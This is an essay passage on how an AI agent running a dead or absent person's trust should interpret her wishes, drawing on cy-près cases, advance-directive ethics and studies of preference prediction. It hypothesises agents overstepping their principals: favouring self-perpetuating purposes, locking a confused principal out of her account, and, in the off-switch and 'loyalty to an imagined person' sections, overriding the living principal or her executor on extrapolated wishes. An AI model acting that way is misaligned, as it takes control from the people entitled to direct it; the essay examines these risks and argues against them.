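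People also disagreed about what the purpose was. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* defends Ott on the ground that the foundation's educational mission stayed the same, which treats the location as only a means to that end. But Barnes had chosen the place and hung the pictures himself, and if the setting was part of what he wanted to teach, the move changed the purpose. In 2023 the same court let the foundation lend some works and temporarily move others within its building, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023). Each change may be reasonable by itself, but a court that compares each new request only with the current rules could eventually leave little of the donor's plan.

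### Must a purpose fail before anyone changes it?

Some people would allow a change only when the purpose has failed. The judges in *Jackson v. Phillips* took this view, holding that a court may not alter a workable gift for reasons of "policy or convenience". If a better use elsewhere were enough to justify a change, almost no gift would be safe, because some other cause could nearly always do more good with the money. For example, money left to a local library could be redirected to a vaccine programme abroad.

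Others think that this wastes too much. Buck's trustees had to apply her instructions to a fortune more than twenty times as large as the one she wrote them for. The public also has a stake in the result, because her bequest was exempt from estate tax as a charitable gift. The survey *Restricted Charitable Gifts* includes the argument that a charity may need to adjust its restrictions over time and knows best which changes to make. But the charity may also have its own reasons for wanting fewer restrictions, so its opinion shouldn't settle the matter.

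Each side also appeals to future donors. If courts rewrite gifts too readily, people may stop giving. But donors may also be disappointed if unforeseen events stop their gifts from achieving what they intended, as Lord Justice Morritt pointed out in an earlier case that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Zedra*. Dale knew of no data on whether changing old gifts discourages new ones, and suggested checking whether giving fell in Britain after Parliament widened cy-près in 1960. Charities do seem to think that donors care. Community foundations usually reserve a power to change a gift's purpose themselves, but after the Buck case, an association of them advertised in the *New York Times*, promising donors gifts "always carrying out the purpose you originally established" without mentioning that power.

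Much of the disagreement depends on what "wasteful" means. In a narrow sense, a gift is wasteful when there is more money than its purpose can use. Courts accepted this ground long before the Uniform Trust Code. *Estate of Puckett*, a 1980 California decision, quotes a leading textbook's view that surplus income is a kind of impossibility, because the trustee can't spend it on anything the donor named. The San Francisco Foundation could win only under a broader sense, in which a gift is wasteful when the money would do more good elsewhere.

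The narrow sense is better for an agent to use. It can be tested with facts about the purpose itself, such as how many people apply and how much they need. To use the broad sense, the agent would have to rank good causes, and it would probably end up replacing its principal's values with those of its developers.

Judges may also favour some causes over others, whatever the formal rule. Ryan studied more than 1,300 American cases decided between 1820 and 2019. He reports that courts were 75.5 per cent more likely to use cy-près if a trust had an educational purpose, and more than twice as likely if it had a medical one. (He used logistic regression, which normally gives odds, so the difference in probability may be smaller.) They were 82.6 per cent less likely to use it when the settlor had said who should get the money if the gift failed. Ryan suggests that judges favour trusts they consider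 especially worthwhile, but he also thinks these trusts may simply be better drafted. He can't separate the two explanations with his data, which include only cases with a published opinion.

Ryan also found that courts seldom had to deal with waste, because trusts ran short of money far more often than they had too much. The Buck Trust, which had too much, was an exception.

### Scholarships for a vanished trade

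In an invented example, a retired court stenographer leaves $600,000 to a trustee, who uses an AI agent to run a scholarship fund. Each year the agent is to give $6,000 to each of four young people from her county who are training as court stenographers at the local college. The fund earns 4 per cent, or $24,000 a year, which exactly covers the awards. Over the next twenty years, the courts switch to automatic transcription and the trade disappears.

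The table shows how the Uniform Trust Code would probably apply to different events along the way.

| Event | Ground for change | What a court could change |
|---|---|---|
| Fees rise to $9,000 and students can't cover the difference | Impracticable administrative term | The size and number of awards |
| Only one person applies each year | Wasteful, in the narrow sense | The use of the spare income |
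| The only remaining course is abroad and costs $48,000 a year | Impracticable | The purpose |
| The last course in the world closes | Impossible | The purpose |
| A new law forbids human stenographers in court | Unlawful, or at least impracticable | The purpose |
| The county has plenty of stenographers but too few nurses | None | Nothing |

With one applicant a year, the agent spends $6,000 and has $18,000 left over. After ten years the surplus is $180,000, before interest. A court could redirect the surplus and keep one stenography scholarship for as long as anyone wants it, which is less drastic than ending all support for stenography while one student is still learning it.

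Inconvenience alone would not be enough to justify changing the instructions. Ryan mentions a 2003 case in which a university asked a Nebraska court to let it turn a student loan fund into a scholarship fund. The court refused because the university could still make the loans.

The agent's own payments could also hide the failure. Suppose the college keeps the stenography course open only because the fund pays for its students. The agent receives four good applications and makes four awards every year, so everything appears to be working, but none of the graduates can find a job. An agent that counts only applications and payments would miss this, so it should also check what happens to the students afterwards.

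Once the purpose has failed, the choice of a replacement depends on which part of the gift the court tries to preserve.

| What stays the same | Possible new purpose | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | Training people to type live captions for deaf audiences | The courtroom |
| The workplace | Training court interpreters | The skill |
| The college | Scholarships for any of its students | The link to a particular trade |
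| The students and their prospects | Training electricians from the county | Any link with courts or writing |
| The subject | A museum of stenography | The students |

Under the old rule of "as near as possible", the captioning course looks strongest because it teaches nearly the same skill. But if software has replaced stenographers, it may soon replace captioners too, or may already have. The third consideration in the English test, that the new purpose must be suitable and effective today, would then count heavily against the course. The museum keeps the subject but helps no students, so it is probably the weakest choice.

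The Uniform Trust Code would leave a judge freer to choose, since captioning, interpreting, electrical work and general scholarships are all arguably consistent with helping young people get an education. Past practice gives some support to the college. Ryan found that when hospitals closed their nursing schools and universities took over the training, courts tended to let the hospitals keep the money because the donors might not have wanted to support a university.

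The spirit of the gift depends on what else is known about the stenographer. If she wrote that the trade had let her raise two children without a degree or a debt, that favours the electricians. If she spent her retirement campaigning for accurate court records, that favours the interpreters, who help courts understand witnesses. A second gift in her will could settle the matter, as Jackson's gift for fugitives helped to do. Without such evidence, the interpreters seem a reasonable compromise, because they do skilled work in the same courtrooms and people may still need them. But this is a guess about a woman who never considered the question, and such guesses are often wrong.

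Without cy-près, the agent might have to keep the money indefinitely, as Farrer's trustees would have done. Under a broad version of the doctrine, the agent could decide in the second year that nurses were more useful than stenographers and never fund a stenographer again.

### Deciding or only proposing

The agent is well placed to notice when the purpose is failing, because it sees the applications and can follow the graduates. It could also research the alternatives in an afternoon, but it shouldn't choose among them on its own authority.

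The law gives this decision to a court partly because the people who manage a gift may be too sure they know what the donor wanted. After the Massachusetts judges ordered Jackson's trustees to give his money to the freed slaves' schools, four of them still refused to pay all of it. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869), they wanted to give the schools at most $5,000 and spend the rest on winning black men the vote, which they believed Jackson would have preferred. One of the four, Jackson's brother Edmund, wrote in a letter that the court had no right to rule on the legacy, according to the letter's catalogue entry. The judges removed all four, saying that they could not revisit their earlier order and that campaigning for the vote was political, not charitable.

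The four may well have been right about what Francis Jackson wanted. But three other trustees he had chosen were willing to pay the schools, so knowing him did not lead the trustees to agree. An AI agent that had read every letter the stenographer wrote could be as confident as Edmund Jackson and as hard to check. The court's process let everyone see the competing proposals. The attorney general could represent the public, the trustees could object to the master's report, and the judges had to give reasons that anyone could read.

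A manager may also gain from a particular result. In *Zedra*, the trustee's scheme would have kept Farrer's fund going, while the Attorney General's would have spent and closed it. A company that charges a monthly fee to run the stenographer's agent would have a reason to prefer a new purpose that lasts for ever. The agent might also favour one if its developers had trained it to keep its tasks going.

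An outside decision-maker protects a donor only if it has to follow the donor's wishes. English kings once had the power to redirect certain charitable gifts, and could ignore the donor's wishes. In one case, a Jewish donor's gift for an assembly to read Jewish law paid for a Christian chapel in a hospital for abandoned children. The judges in *Jackson v. Phillips* distinguished this royal power from their own, which they could use only to carry out the donor's intentions. A developer or operator that could redirect an agent's money to whatever cause it preferred would have a power similar to the king's.

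The main drawback of going to court is the cost. Legal fees in the Buck case came to more than $12 million, and even a simple application might use up the money for several years of the stenographer's scholarships. In England, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can also approve new purposes, so a change doesn't always require a court.

An agent that may not decide still has a duty to speak up. In a 1948 case that the Court of Appeal quotes in *Zedra*, Lord Simonds said that when a charity's purpose becomes superfluous or illegal, its trustees have a duty to apply for a new scheme. The agent should likewise tell the trustee early, while one or two students are still applying and there is time to collect evidence. It should report the number of applicants, what happened to past graduates and how much money is unspent. It should also set out several possible purposes, including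 those it doesn't favour, and any evidence of what the stenographer would have thought of them. Meanwhile, it should keep paying the students it has already accepted and save the remaining money.

The stenographer could also have given her trustee a limited power to change the purpose without a court. The San Francisco Foundation had such a power but needed a unanimous vote to use it, and its members voted four to two in favour on the Buck Trust, with one abstention. Cook said he had never known about the power and would not have recommended the foundation to Buck if he had. The stenographer would know about her trustee's power because she would write it herself. She might say that if fewer than two people apply in three consecutive years, the trustee may support training for another skilled trade in the county, preferably one that needs no degree. The agent could count the applicants and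 tell the trustee when the condition was met, and nobody would have to guess whether she cared more about shorthand or about the students.

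## Which of a person's wishes should the agent serve?

Courts that interpret wills or redirect gifts try to do what the dead person wanted, but this can mean several things. Suppose the photographer put her archive into a trust and left instructions to give the licence income to the local library. The trustee uses her agent to make the payments. After she dies, her disabled brother's carer starts charging more than he can afford. Nobody asked the photographer what she would want in that case, though she always put her brother first. He hid from her that he dislikes the carer and would rather move to be near his friends.

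| What the agent serves | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| What she said | The library |
| What she would say about this case, knowing only what she knew | The carer |
| What she would want if she were better informed | Her brother's move |
| What is good for her or for others | Perhaps a vaccine programme abroad |

Anyone can check whether the agent paid the library. Further down the table, the agent needs more information and relies more on its own judgement, so its mistakes become harder to catch.

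Most of the evidence on this choice comes from medicine, where doctors and relatives regularly have to decide for patients who can't.

### Living wills and proxies

An advance directive can be a living will, which describes the treatment a person would want, or it can name a proxy to decide. Many people do both. If a patient has named no proxy, most American states give the decision to a relative, chosen by a fixed order of priority.

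The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual ranking of standards for a proxy, who decides for a patient who has lost the capacity to decide. The proxy should follow a written directive if there is one. Otherwise the proxy should use substituted judgment, which means using the patient's past decisions and values to work out what she would have chosen. The proxy should consider her best interests only if too little is known about her to do this. Best interests have traditionally meant what a reasonable person would want, such as comfort and freedom from pain. Competent adults may refuse treatment that would be good for them, and proponents of this ranking think they should keep that right after they lose the capacity to use it.

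Proxies may not keep to this order. *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* (Nicholas et al., 2024) reports a national American survey in which respondents were more likely to say that a proxy should choose comfort care if the patient had dementia, even when the patient's directive asked for life-extending treatment. They seem to have applied their own views about whether such a life was worth extending.

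### Why living wills often fail

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argued that living wills had failed and that governments should stop promoting them. For a living will to work, people have to write one, know what they will want and express it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider found problems at every step:

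- Only about 18 per cent of Americans had a living will.
- Across eleven studies, 71 per cent of people's preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, and nearly a third changed over periods as short as two years.
- In one experiment, 12 per cent of 201 elderly people accepted a treatment when researchers described it negatively, and 30 per cent accepted it when they described it positively.
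- When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the most common answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."
- Of 182 hospital patients who had completed a living will, only 16 per cent had the form in their charts.

Fagerlin and Schneider preferred durable powers of attorney to living wills, because choosing a trusted person is simpler than choosing treatments for an unknown illness, and that person will know more when a decision is needed. They would still recommend living wills to some patients with specific, strong preferences and an imminent crisis.

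Later evidence is more favourable to living wills. I.M. Matters (2010) describes a study of 3,746 Americans who died aged 60 or over, in which people with advance directives generally got the care they had specified. But the researchers got their information from proxies after the deaths, and a proxy may prefer to remember having followed instructions. Many of these patients might also have received the same care without a directive. HealthExec's *Two-thirds of patients haven't completed advance directives for end-of-life care* reports that 29.3 per cent of more than 795,000 people had a living will.

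An AI agent would avoid some of these problems, since it can keep the document and read it whenever it needs to, but a person's preferences can still change. However, the photographer spent years granting and refusing licences, so her instructions about licences are probably more reliable than a healthy person's instructions about life on a ventilator. While she is alive, the agent could ask her the same question in different words a few months apart. If her answers differ, it should treat the instruction as tentative.

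### Margo

Living wills raise a harder problem when they work as intended. As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novel in a random order. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known (Carter 2022, *Advance Directives*). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. He thought that if she then caught pneumonia, her doctors should follow the directive and let her die, even though antibiotics would cure her.

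One of Dworkin's arguments is that autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life, protects people's ability to shape their lives according to their own values (*Autonomy and the Demented Self*, 1986). Decisions about how one's life should end are part of this. Dworkin rejects the view that people have this right because they usually know their own interests best. On that view, Margo's directive would carry little weight, because she had never experienced dementia when she wrote it. He points out that autonomy also protects choices people know to be bad for them, such as refusing treatment they need so that someone else can have it.

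Dworkin tests this idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions. If the man is mentally competent and begs for blood because he finds he wants to live, the doctors should give it to him. If an accident has deranged him and he begs for it, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it, at least if they are confident that he would recover his senses and be appalled at having received it. The deranged man wants the blood as much as the competent one does, but he no longer has the capacity to revoke his earlier decision.

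Dworkin's other argument is that continued life is not in Margo's interests. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which are in achieving what one values, whether or not one experiences it. A parent has a critical interest in her child doing well. Margo has an experiential interest in the pleasure of painting, but her wish not to end her life in dementia reflected a critical interest, which Dworkin argues is still hers even though she can no longer understand it. Since he thinks critical interests matter more, he believes autonomy and her best interests both favour letting her die.

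### Replies to Dworkin

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in 1986 that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future. On this view, Margo's doctors can't help her by satisfying her old wish to avoid dementia, because she no longer cares about it. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose memory and personality have changed so much is still the same person. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argued that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

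Dworkin can answer the point about time with the example of a sailor who loved his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake after he dies, which means people can still satisfy at least some past interests. But this doesn't show that a past interest should outweigh the life of someone who still enjoys living.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's claims that patients with dementia can't form critical interests and that they lack the capacity for autonomy. She separates the ability to value something from the ability to act on that value. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may firmly believe in helping others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska thinks such a person's present values should count, and that the proxy should help the person act on them. Whether this reply applies depends on the patient. Margo's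 daily painting might express something she values, or it might only be a pleasant habit.

Carter suggests that Dworkin could call these later values inauthentic, like opinions someone expresses under a hallucinogenic drug. She rejects this because people's values often change for good reasons. When she was young, for example, she was certain that she needed a career in music. She thinks a proxy should look for what the patient authentically prefers, given the patient's present settled dispositions as well as her past decisions. In a simple case like Margo's, where a painless treatment would save her life, this means treating her.

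Much also depends on why Margo signed. If she signed because she expected dementia to make her miserable, the directive rests on a false belief. If she thought living without her memory was degrading however happy she was, her happiness is no reason to set the directive aside. Fagerlin and Schneider note that healthy people often think they would rather die than be disabled, then change their minds when they fall ill. The person who helps write a directive could therefore ask, "Would you still want this if you seemed happy?"

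An AI agent may be able to satisfy both a person's earlier and later wishes. Suppose the photographer told her agent never to part with her original prints, then developed dementia and now loves giving them to the nurses. The agent could order copies for her to give away, so that she keeps the pleasure of giving and the archive stays intact. Margo's doctors can't compromise this way, because she either gets the antibiotics or she doesn't.

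### The Dutch ruling

In 2016 a doctor at a Dutch nursing home ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had signed a request for euthanasia. According to Aleteia's *Dementia patients can still be killed even with a change of mind* (2020), she had written that she wanted to choose the moment herself, while still mentally competent. Prosecutors said she gave mixed signals after entering the home. Family members held her down on the day she died.

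*Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) explains that the doctor was the first to face prosecution under the Netherlands' 2002 euthanasia law. A lower court acquitted her of murder in 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court to clarify the law, with no further consequences for her.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia from a patient who can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia, if the request specifically covers that situation. The doctor should interpret the request in light of her other circumstances as well as its wording, and can't carry it out if her behaviour or words show that her condition is different from the one she described. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The court saw reason for the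 doctor to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

Under these rules, a doctor could not give Margo euthanasia while she was happy, whatever she had written, because a patient must both have asked for it in advance and be suffering when it is given. The ruling doesn't settle Dworkin's own example, in which Margo had refused treatment, because withholding an antibiotic is legally different from giving a lethal injection. But requiring both conditions is a sensible precaution for any irreversible act. If the photographer had told her agent to sell her house once she had dementia, the agent should first check that she is not living there contentedly.

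The hardest part of the ruling is deciding what a patient's behaviour means. A woman who pulls away from a needle may be objecting to her death or only to the needle. The court said doctors should expect irrational or unpredictable behaviour, and that this could be a reason to give medication beforehand. Sedation makes the procedure calmer but also stops the patient from showing that she objects. An AI agent would do something similar if it locked a confused principal out of her account to stop her cancelling her own instructions. It should instead refer her attempts to cancel to whoever now looks after her affairs.

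### When no later self remains

Almost all the replies to Dworkin depend on a living patient. Once the photographer is dead, she has no new values, no pleasures to lose and no behaviour that might show a change of mind. The conflict between her earlier and later selves is over. If she has any interests left, they are critical ones, like the sailor's interest in his boat. (Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead at all.)

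This strengthens the case for following what she said, or what she would have said about a new situation. It also removes a safeguard, because the agent can't test a dead woman's instructions against her present suffering, as the Dutch court could with a patient's written request. The agent can only look at how the instructions affect living people, such as her brother or the fisherman's daughter.

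The best-interests standard also has very little to apply to after a person dies. An agent can't make the photographer more comfortable. If it sends her money to a vaccine programme and claims to be acting in her best interests, it is really acting on a view about what is good for other people, and that view probably came from its developers.

A missing principal, unlike a dead one, can still change her mind without the agent knowing. She may have changed it about the library years ago. The agent should therefore prefer decisions that she could reverse if she came back, even if it would act more decisively after a confirmed death.

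### How much leeway people want

People can avoid some of these disputes by saying how strictly others should follow their instructions. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues interviewed 150 mentally competent patients and asked whether dialysis should continue if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a doctor and proxy should have to override that choice if doing so would be in the patient's best interests.

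| Leeway | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| A little | 19% |
| A lot | 11% |
| Complete | 31% |

No single default would suit this group. A strict rule would deny leeway to the proxies of the 61 per cent who wanted to give some, while complete leeway would let proxies override the wishes of the 39 per cent who wanted to give none. A compromise would suit at most 30 per cent, because the other 70 per cent chose either no leeway or complete leeway.

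Two large American studies of seriously ill and elderly patients, SUPPORT and HELP, also found that many people were willing to let others decide. Fagerlin and Schneider report that 78.0 per cent of patients in SUPPORT and 70.8 per cent in HELP would rather have their family and doctor make the final decision about resuscitation than have their own preferences followed.

A newer study, *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013), asked 503 people aged 50 or over whether they would want to take part in medical research if they developed dementia, and whether a close relative could go against their choice. Depending on the type of research, between 57 and 71 per cent would give the relative some or complete leeway. Some participants then spent a day hearing from experts and discussing the subject with each other. Their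 willingness to give leeway stayed the same or rose, which suggests it wasn't simply due to a lack of information. The study doesn't replicate Sehgal's, because it concerned research instead of treatment.

Kim and colleagues also found that people were more willing to let a relative override their consent to research than their refusal. Of those willing to take part, 74 to 81 per cent would let a relative keep them out, but only 36 to 43 per cent of those unwilling would let a relative enrol them. If people feel the same way about other instructions, an agent should be slower to override an instruction not to do something than an instruction to do it.

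The people in these studies gave leeway to relatives and doctors. Someone who trusts her husband to depart from her instructions may not want software to do the same, so an AI agent shouldn't assume these percentages apply to it.

The best solution is to ask people while they can still answer. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Advance Directives* recommends that clinicians record how strictly a patient wants her written choices followed and how much leeway her proxy should have. But experts surveyed for *Mapping advance care planning and advance directives in Latin America* reported that clinicians usually ask about leeway in seven countries and seldom do in eight others. Some written directives also state how much leeway the proxy has, and *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* describes one that gives the proxy complete leeway.

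An AI agent could ask how strictly to follow each instruction. The photographer might want her order to delete her diaries followed exactly, but let her trustee relax the licensing rule whenever it seemed sensible.

### Extrapolated wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, proposed a standard in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that, unlike the usual medical standards, is based on what a wiser version of the person would want. He gives the example of someone who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. She picks box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense she wants the box she picked, but in another she wants box B, because she would choose it if she knew where the diamond was.

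Yudkowsky extended this idea well beyond missing facts, asking what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He proposed that a superintelligent AI system serving humanity as a whole should act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, but the same question arises for one person.

Supplying a missing fact is fairly uncontroversial, since some courts can already correct a will that rests on a false belief. The photographer's ignorance of her brother's unhappiness is similar, though a court might still hesitate to rewrite a gift to the library because of it.

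Predicting what the photographer would want after growing wiser is much harder. After ten more years of reflection, she might have decided that selling portraits of poor people was exploitative and that someone should destroy the archive. She might equally have decided that the portraits were the best thing she ever did. Her conclusion could depend on which books she read and whom she talked to. Margo's case is hard for the same reason, because if she had known how happy she would be, she might have torn up her directive or signed it anyway.

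Yudkowsky recognised that an extrapolation can be uncertain, that a person's wishes can contradict each other, and that the result can be so far from her present views that she wouldn't recognise it. He therefore wanted extrapolated wishes to have strong power to stop actions that people would regret, but required much more confidence before an AI system did something that people couldn't understand. The same rule would suit the photographer's agent. A guess about what she would have come to believe might justify delaying an irreversible step, but never destroying the archive.

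### Loyalty to an imagined person

A common objection, which Max Harms shares, is that an agent loyal to a wiser, imagined person may resist the real one.

The arithmetic of the off-switch game shows how this could happen. In the example of the fisherman's portrait, acting alone was worth 2 and deferring to someone who judged correctly with probability r was worth 10r − 4. If the right answer is whatever the living photographer wants, she is almost always right, so the agent waits for her. But if the right answer is whatever a wiser version of her would want, the agent's estimate of r falls the more it idealises her. If it puts r at 55 per cent, deferring is worth only 1.5, so it grants the licence without waiting for her answer.

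The objection is weaker after she dies, because the agent can no longer override her in this way. An agent that asks what she would have wanted if she had known some further fact isn't defying anyone.

But the agent may resist other people for the same reason. Four of Francis Jackson's trustees defied a court because they thought they knew what he would have wanted after abolition. An agent loyal to a dead photographer as it imagines her could likewise conclude that her executor doesn't understand her well enough to give it orders.

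The photographer's death also removes the best check on the agent's predictions. While she was alive, she could correct the agent when it was wrong about what she would come to believe. Afterwards, the agent might start to treat its own past decisions as evidence of her character, and after many years its idea of her could resemble the agent more than it resembles her.

Suppose the agent must obey a person while she is alive but, after she dies, may act on what a wiser version of her would want. The agent would then see her death as an improvement, because she could no longer give it mistaken orders. This would give it a reason to accept weak evidence that she had died when she was still alive. The agent should therefore have no more freedom to act on such extrapolated wishes after her death than it had before.

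The agent can still make suggestions based on what a person would probably have wanted. It could tell the trustee that the photographer's brother wants to move, and that she would probably have paid for this if she had known. The trustee can check both claims by asking the brother and looking at how she treated him. Nobody can check a claim that ten more years of reflection would have turned her against her own pictures, so the agent should leave the archive alone.

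## How well can anyone predict what an absent person would have chosen?

Once an agent goes beyond what its principal said, it has to predict what she would have chosen. Most tests of such predictions come from medicine. Researchers ask patients which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide, then ask a relative to guess the answers. Relatives guess right about two-thirds of the time, and most software does about as well.

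### Relatives

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The studies used 151 hypothetical scenarios, and more than 90 per cent of these involved treatment the patient would need to stay alive. In one, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and the doctor asks whether to try to revive them if their heart stops. Across 19,526 paired answers, the proxies correctly predicted the patient's choice 68 per cent of the time.

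Proxies whom patients had chosen were no better at predicting their treatment choices than next of kin. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either. Accuracy may be lower in real decisions, because a relative at a hospital bedside is under more stress than one filling in a questionnaire.

Later evidence gives a similar figure but is less clear about whether talking helps. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies on patients with impaired thinking, found a median accuracy of 71 per cent. In one of its studies, with 50 pairs, proxies who had discussed the patient's preferences were much more accurate. In another, proxies did better after listening to the patient talk about their values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites earlier research suggesting that these conversations mainly make proxies less likely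 to answer "I don't know". Perhaps it depends on what people discuss. A husband who has heard that his wife dreads being a burden may feel more able to say whether she would want dialysis without being much more accurate.

### Guessing without knowing the patient

A score of 68 per cent is hard to judge without knowing how well a stranger would do. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and proxies considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Of the patients, 195 wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The proxies were right 96 per cent of the time and identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

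Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce. The proxies also answered yes for 195 patients, so by chance alone the two sides would have agreed with probability 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is therefore

κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

Over the study's four scenarios, the proxies were right 76.5 per cent of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

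Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared proxies with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the proxies in 78.4 per cent. (Both beat 68 per cent, probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier.)

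Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so the researchers had to judge whether the description sounded hopeful, which gave them some leeway in applying the rule. Still, relatives who had lived with the patient for years predicted no better overall than this rule, which was close to an opinion poll. The relatives and the rule may have been right about different patients, in which case combining their predictions would help.

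### How stable people's choices are

People's own answers also change, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. Fagerlin and Schneider reported that 71 per cent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a later review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

Suppose people have settled preferences but give the wrong answer with probability e each time someone asks. Two answers to a yes-or-no question then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.71 when e is about 0.18. A relative who knew the settled preference would match any one answer only 82 per cent of the time. If the answers differ because people really change their minds, a relative relying on an old conversation would be right 71 per cent of the time, even if they had understood it perfectly. Compared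 with either limit, 68 per cent is a better score than it first appears.

### Statistical predictors

If a crude rule can match relatives, a better one might beat them. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the Patient Preference Predictor, which the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations.
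2. They fit a statistical model that relates these characteristics to the choices.
3. When a patient who left no instructions loses the capacity to decide, a doctor enters the patient's characteristics and condition.
4. The model returns the probability that someone like this patient would want the treatment.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) built what they call the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third added personal preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested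 them on the rest. The best accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

Predicting better than the partners is useful, but the stroke study showed that partners can be a weak standard. If 65 per cent of the participants wanted resuscitation, for example, always answering yes would be right 65 per cent of the time, and the best model would have improved on that by less than six percentage points.

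### A predictor for one patient

Critics object that the statistical predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence. Even if we knew that most women of 26 would refuse a feeding tube, we would still know nothing about one woman's reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to meet this objection with a language model adapted to the individual.

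The developers would first collect text by or about the patient, ideally with her permission. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records, and her answers to questionnaires or to games that make her trade one value against another. They would then fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on this material. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by repeating them more often in the training.

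Doctors or relatives would then describe her situation to the model. It would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much to involve her family), and how strongly she would feel about each. The people deciding would use the prediction as evidence, but the decision would remain theirs.

Earp and his colleagues knew of no such system in 2024. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine), now describes an early prototype that agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time. The prototype learns from answers to structured questions about medical scenarios, which should be more informative than old emails. But NUS Medicine doesn't report how many people took part or how often a simple guess would have been right.

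Two other tests used the language model GPT-4 and synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic cancer patients who each chose between pairs of treatments. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

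The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic kidney patients. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice between two transplants 75.5 per cent of the time after seeing one earlier choice, and 80.0 per cent after seeing five. A statistical model generated the patients' choices, so the test shows that GPT-4 can pick up a regular pattern from a few examples, but a real person may be less regular. The photographer's agent has many of her past licensing decisions to learn from, but these results suggest that it will learn the most from the first few.

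### Simulations of named people

Other researchers have tried to simulate a person's answers to a wide range of questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave a language model each participant's full transcript and told it to answer as that person would.

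On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the simulations chose the same answer as the participant 69 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 27 per cent, since the questions had nearly four options on average. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81 per cent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the paper's best-known result, that the simulations matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did. Simulations that used only age, sex, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent by the same measure.

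The interviews helped, and most of the benefit remained when the researchers deleted 80 per cent of each transcript. But the interviews made no significant difference to the error in predicting how people would play economic games for real money. An agent handling a dead woman's income should probably give that result more weight than the opinion survey results.

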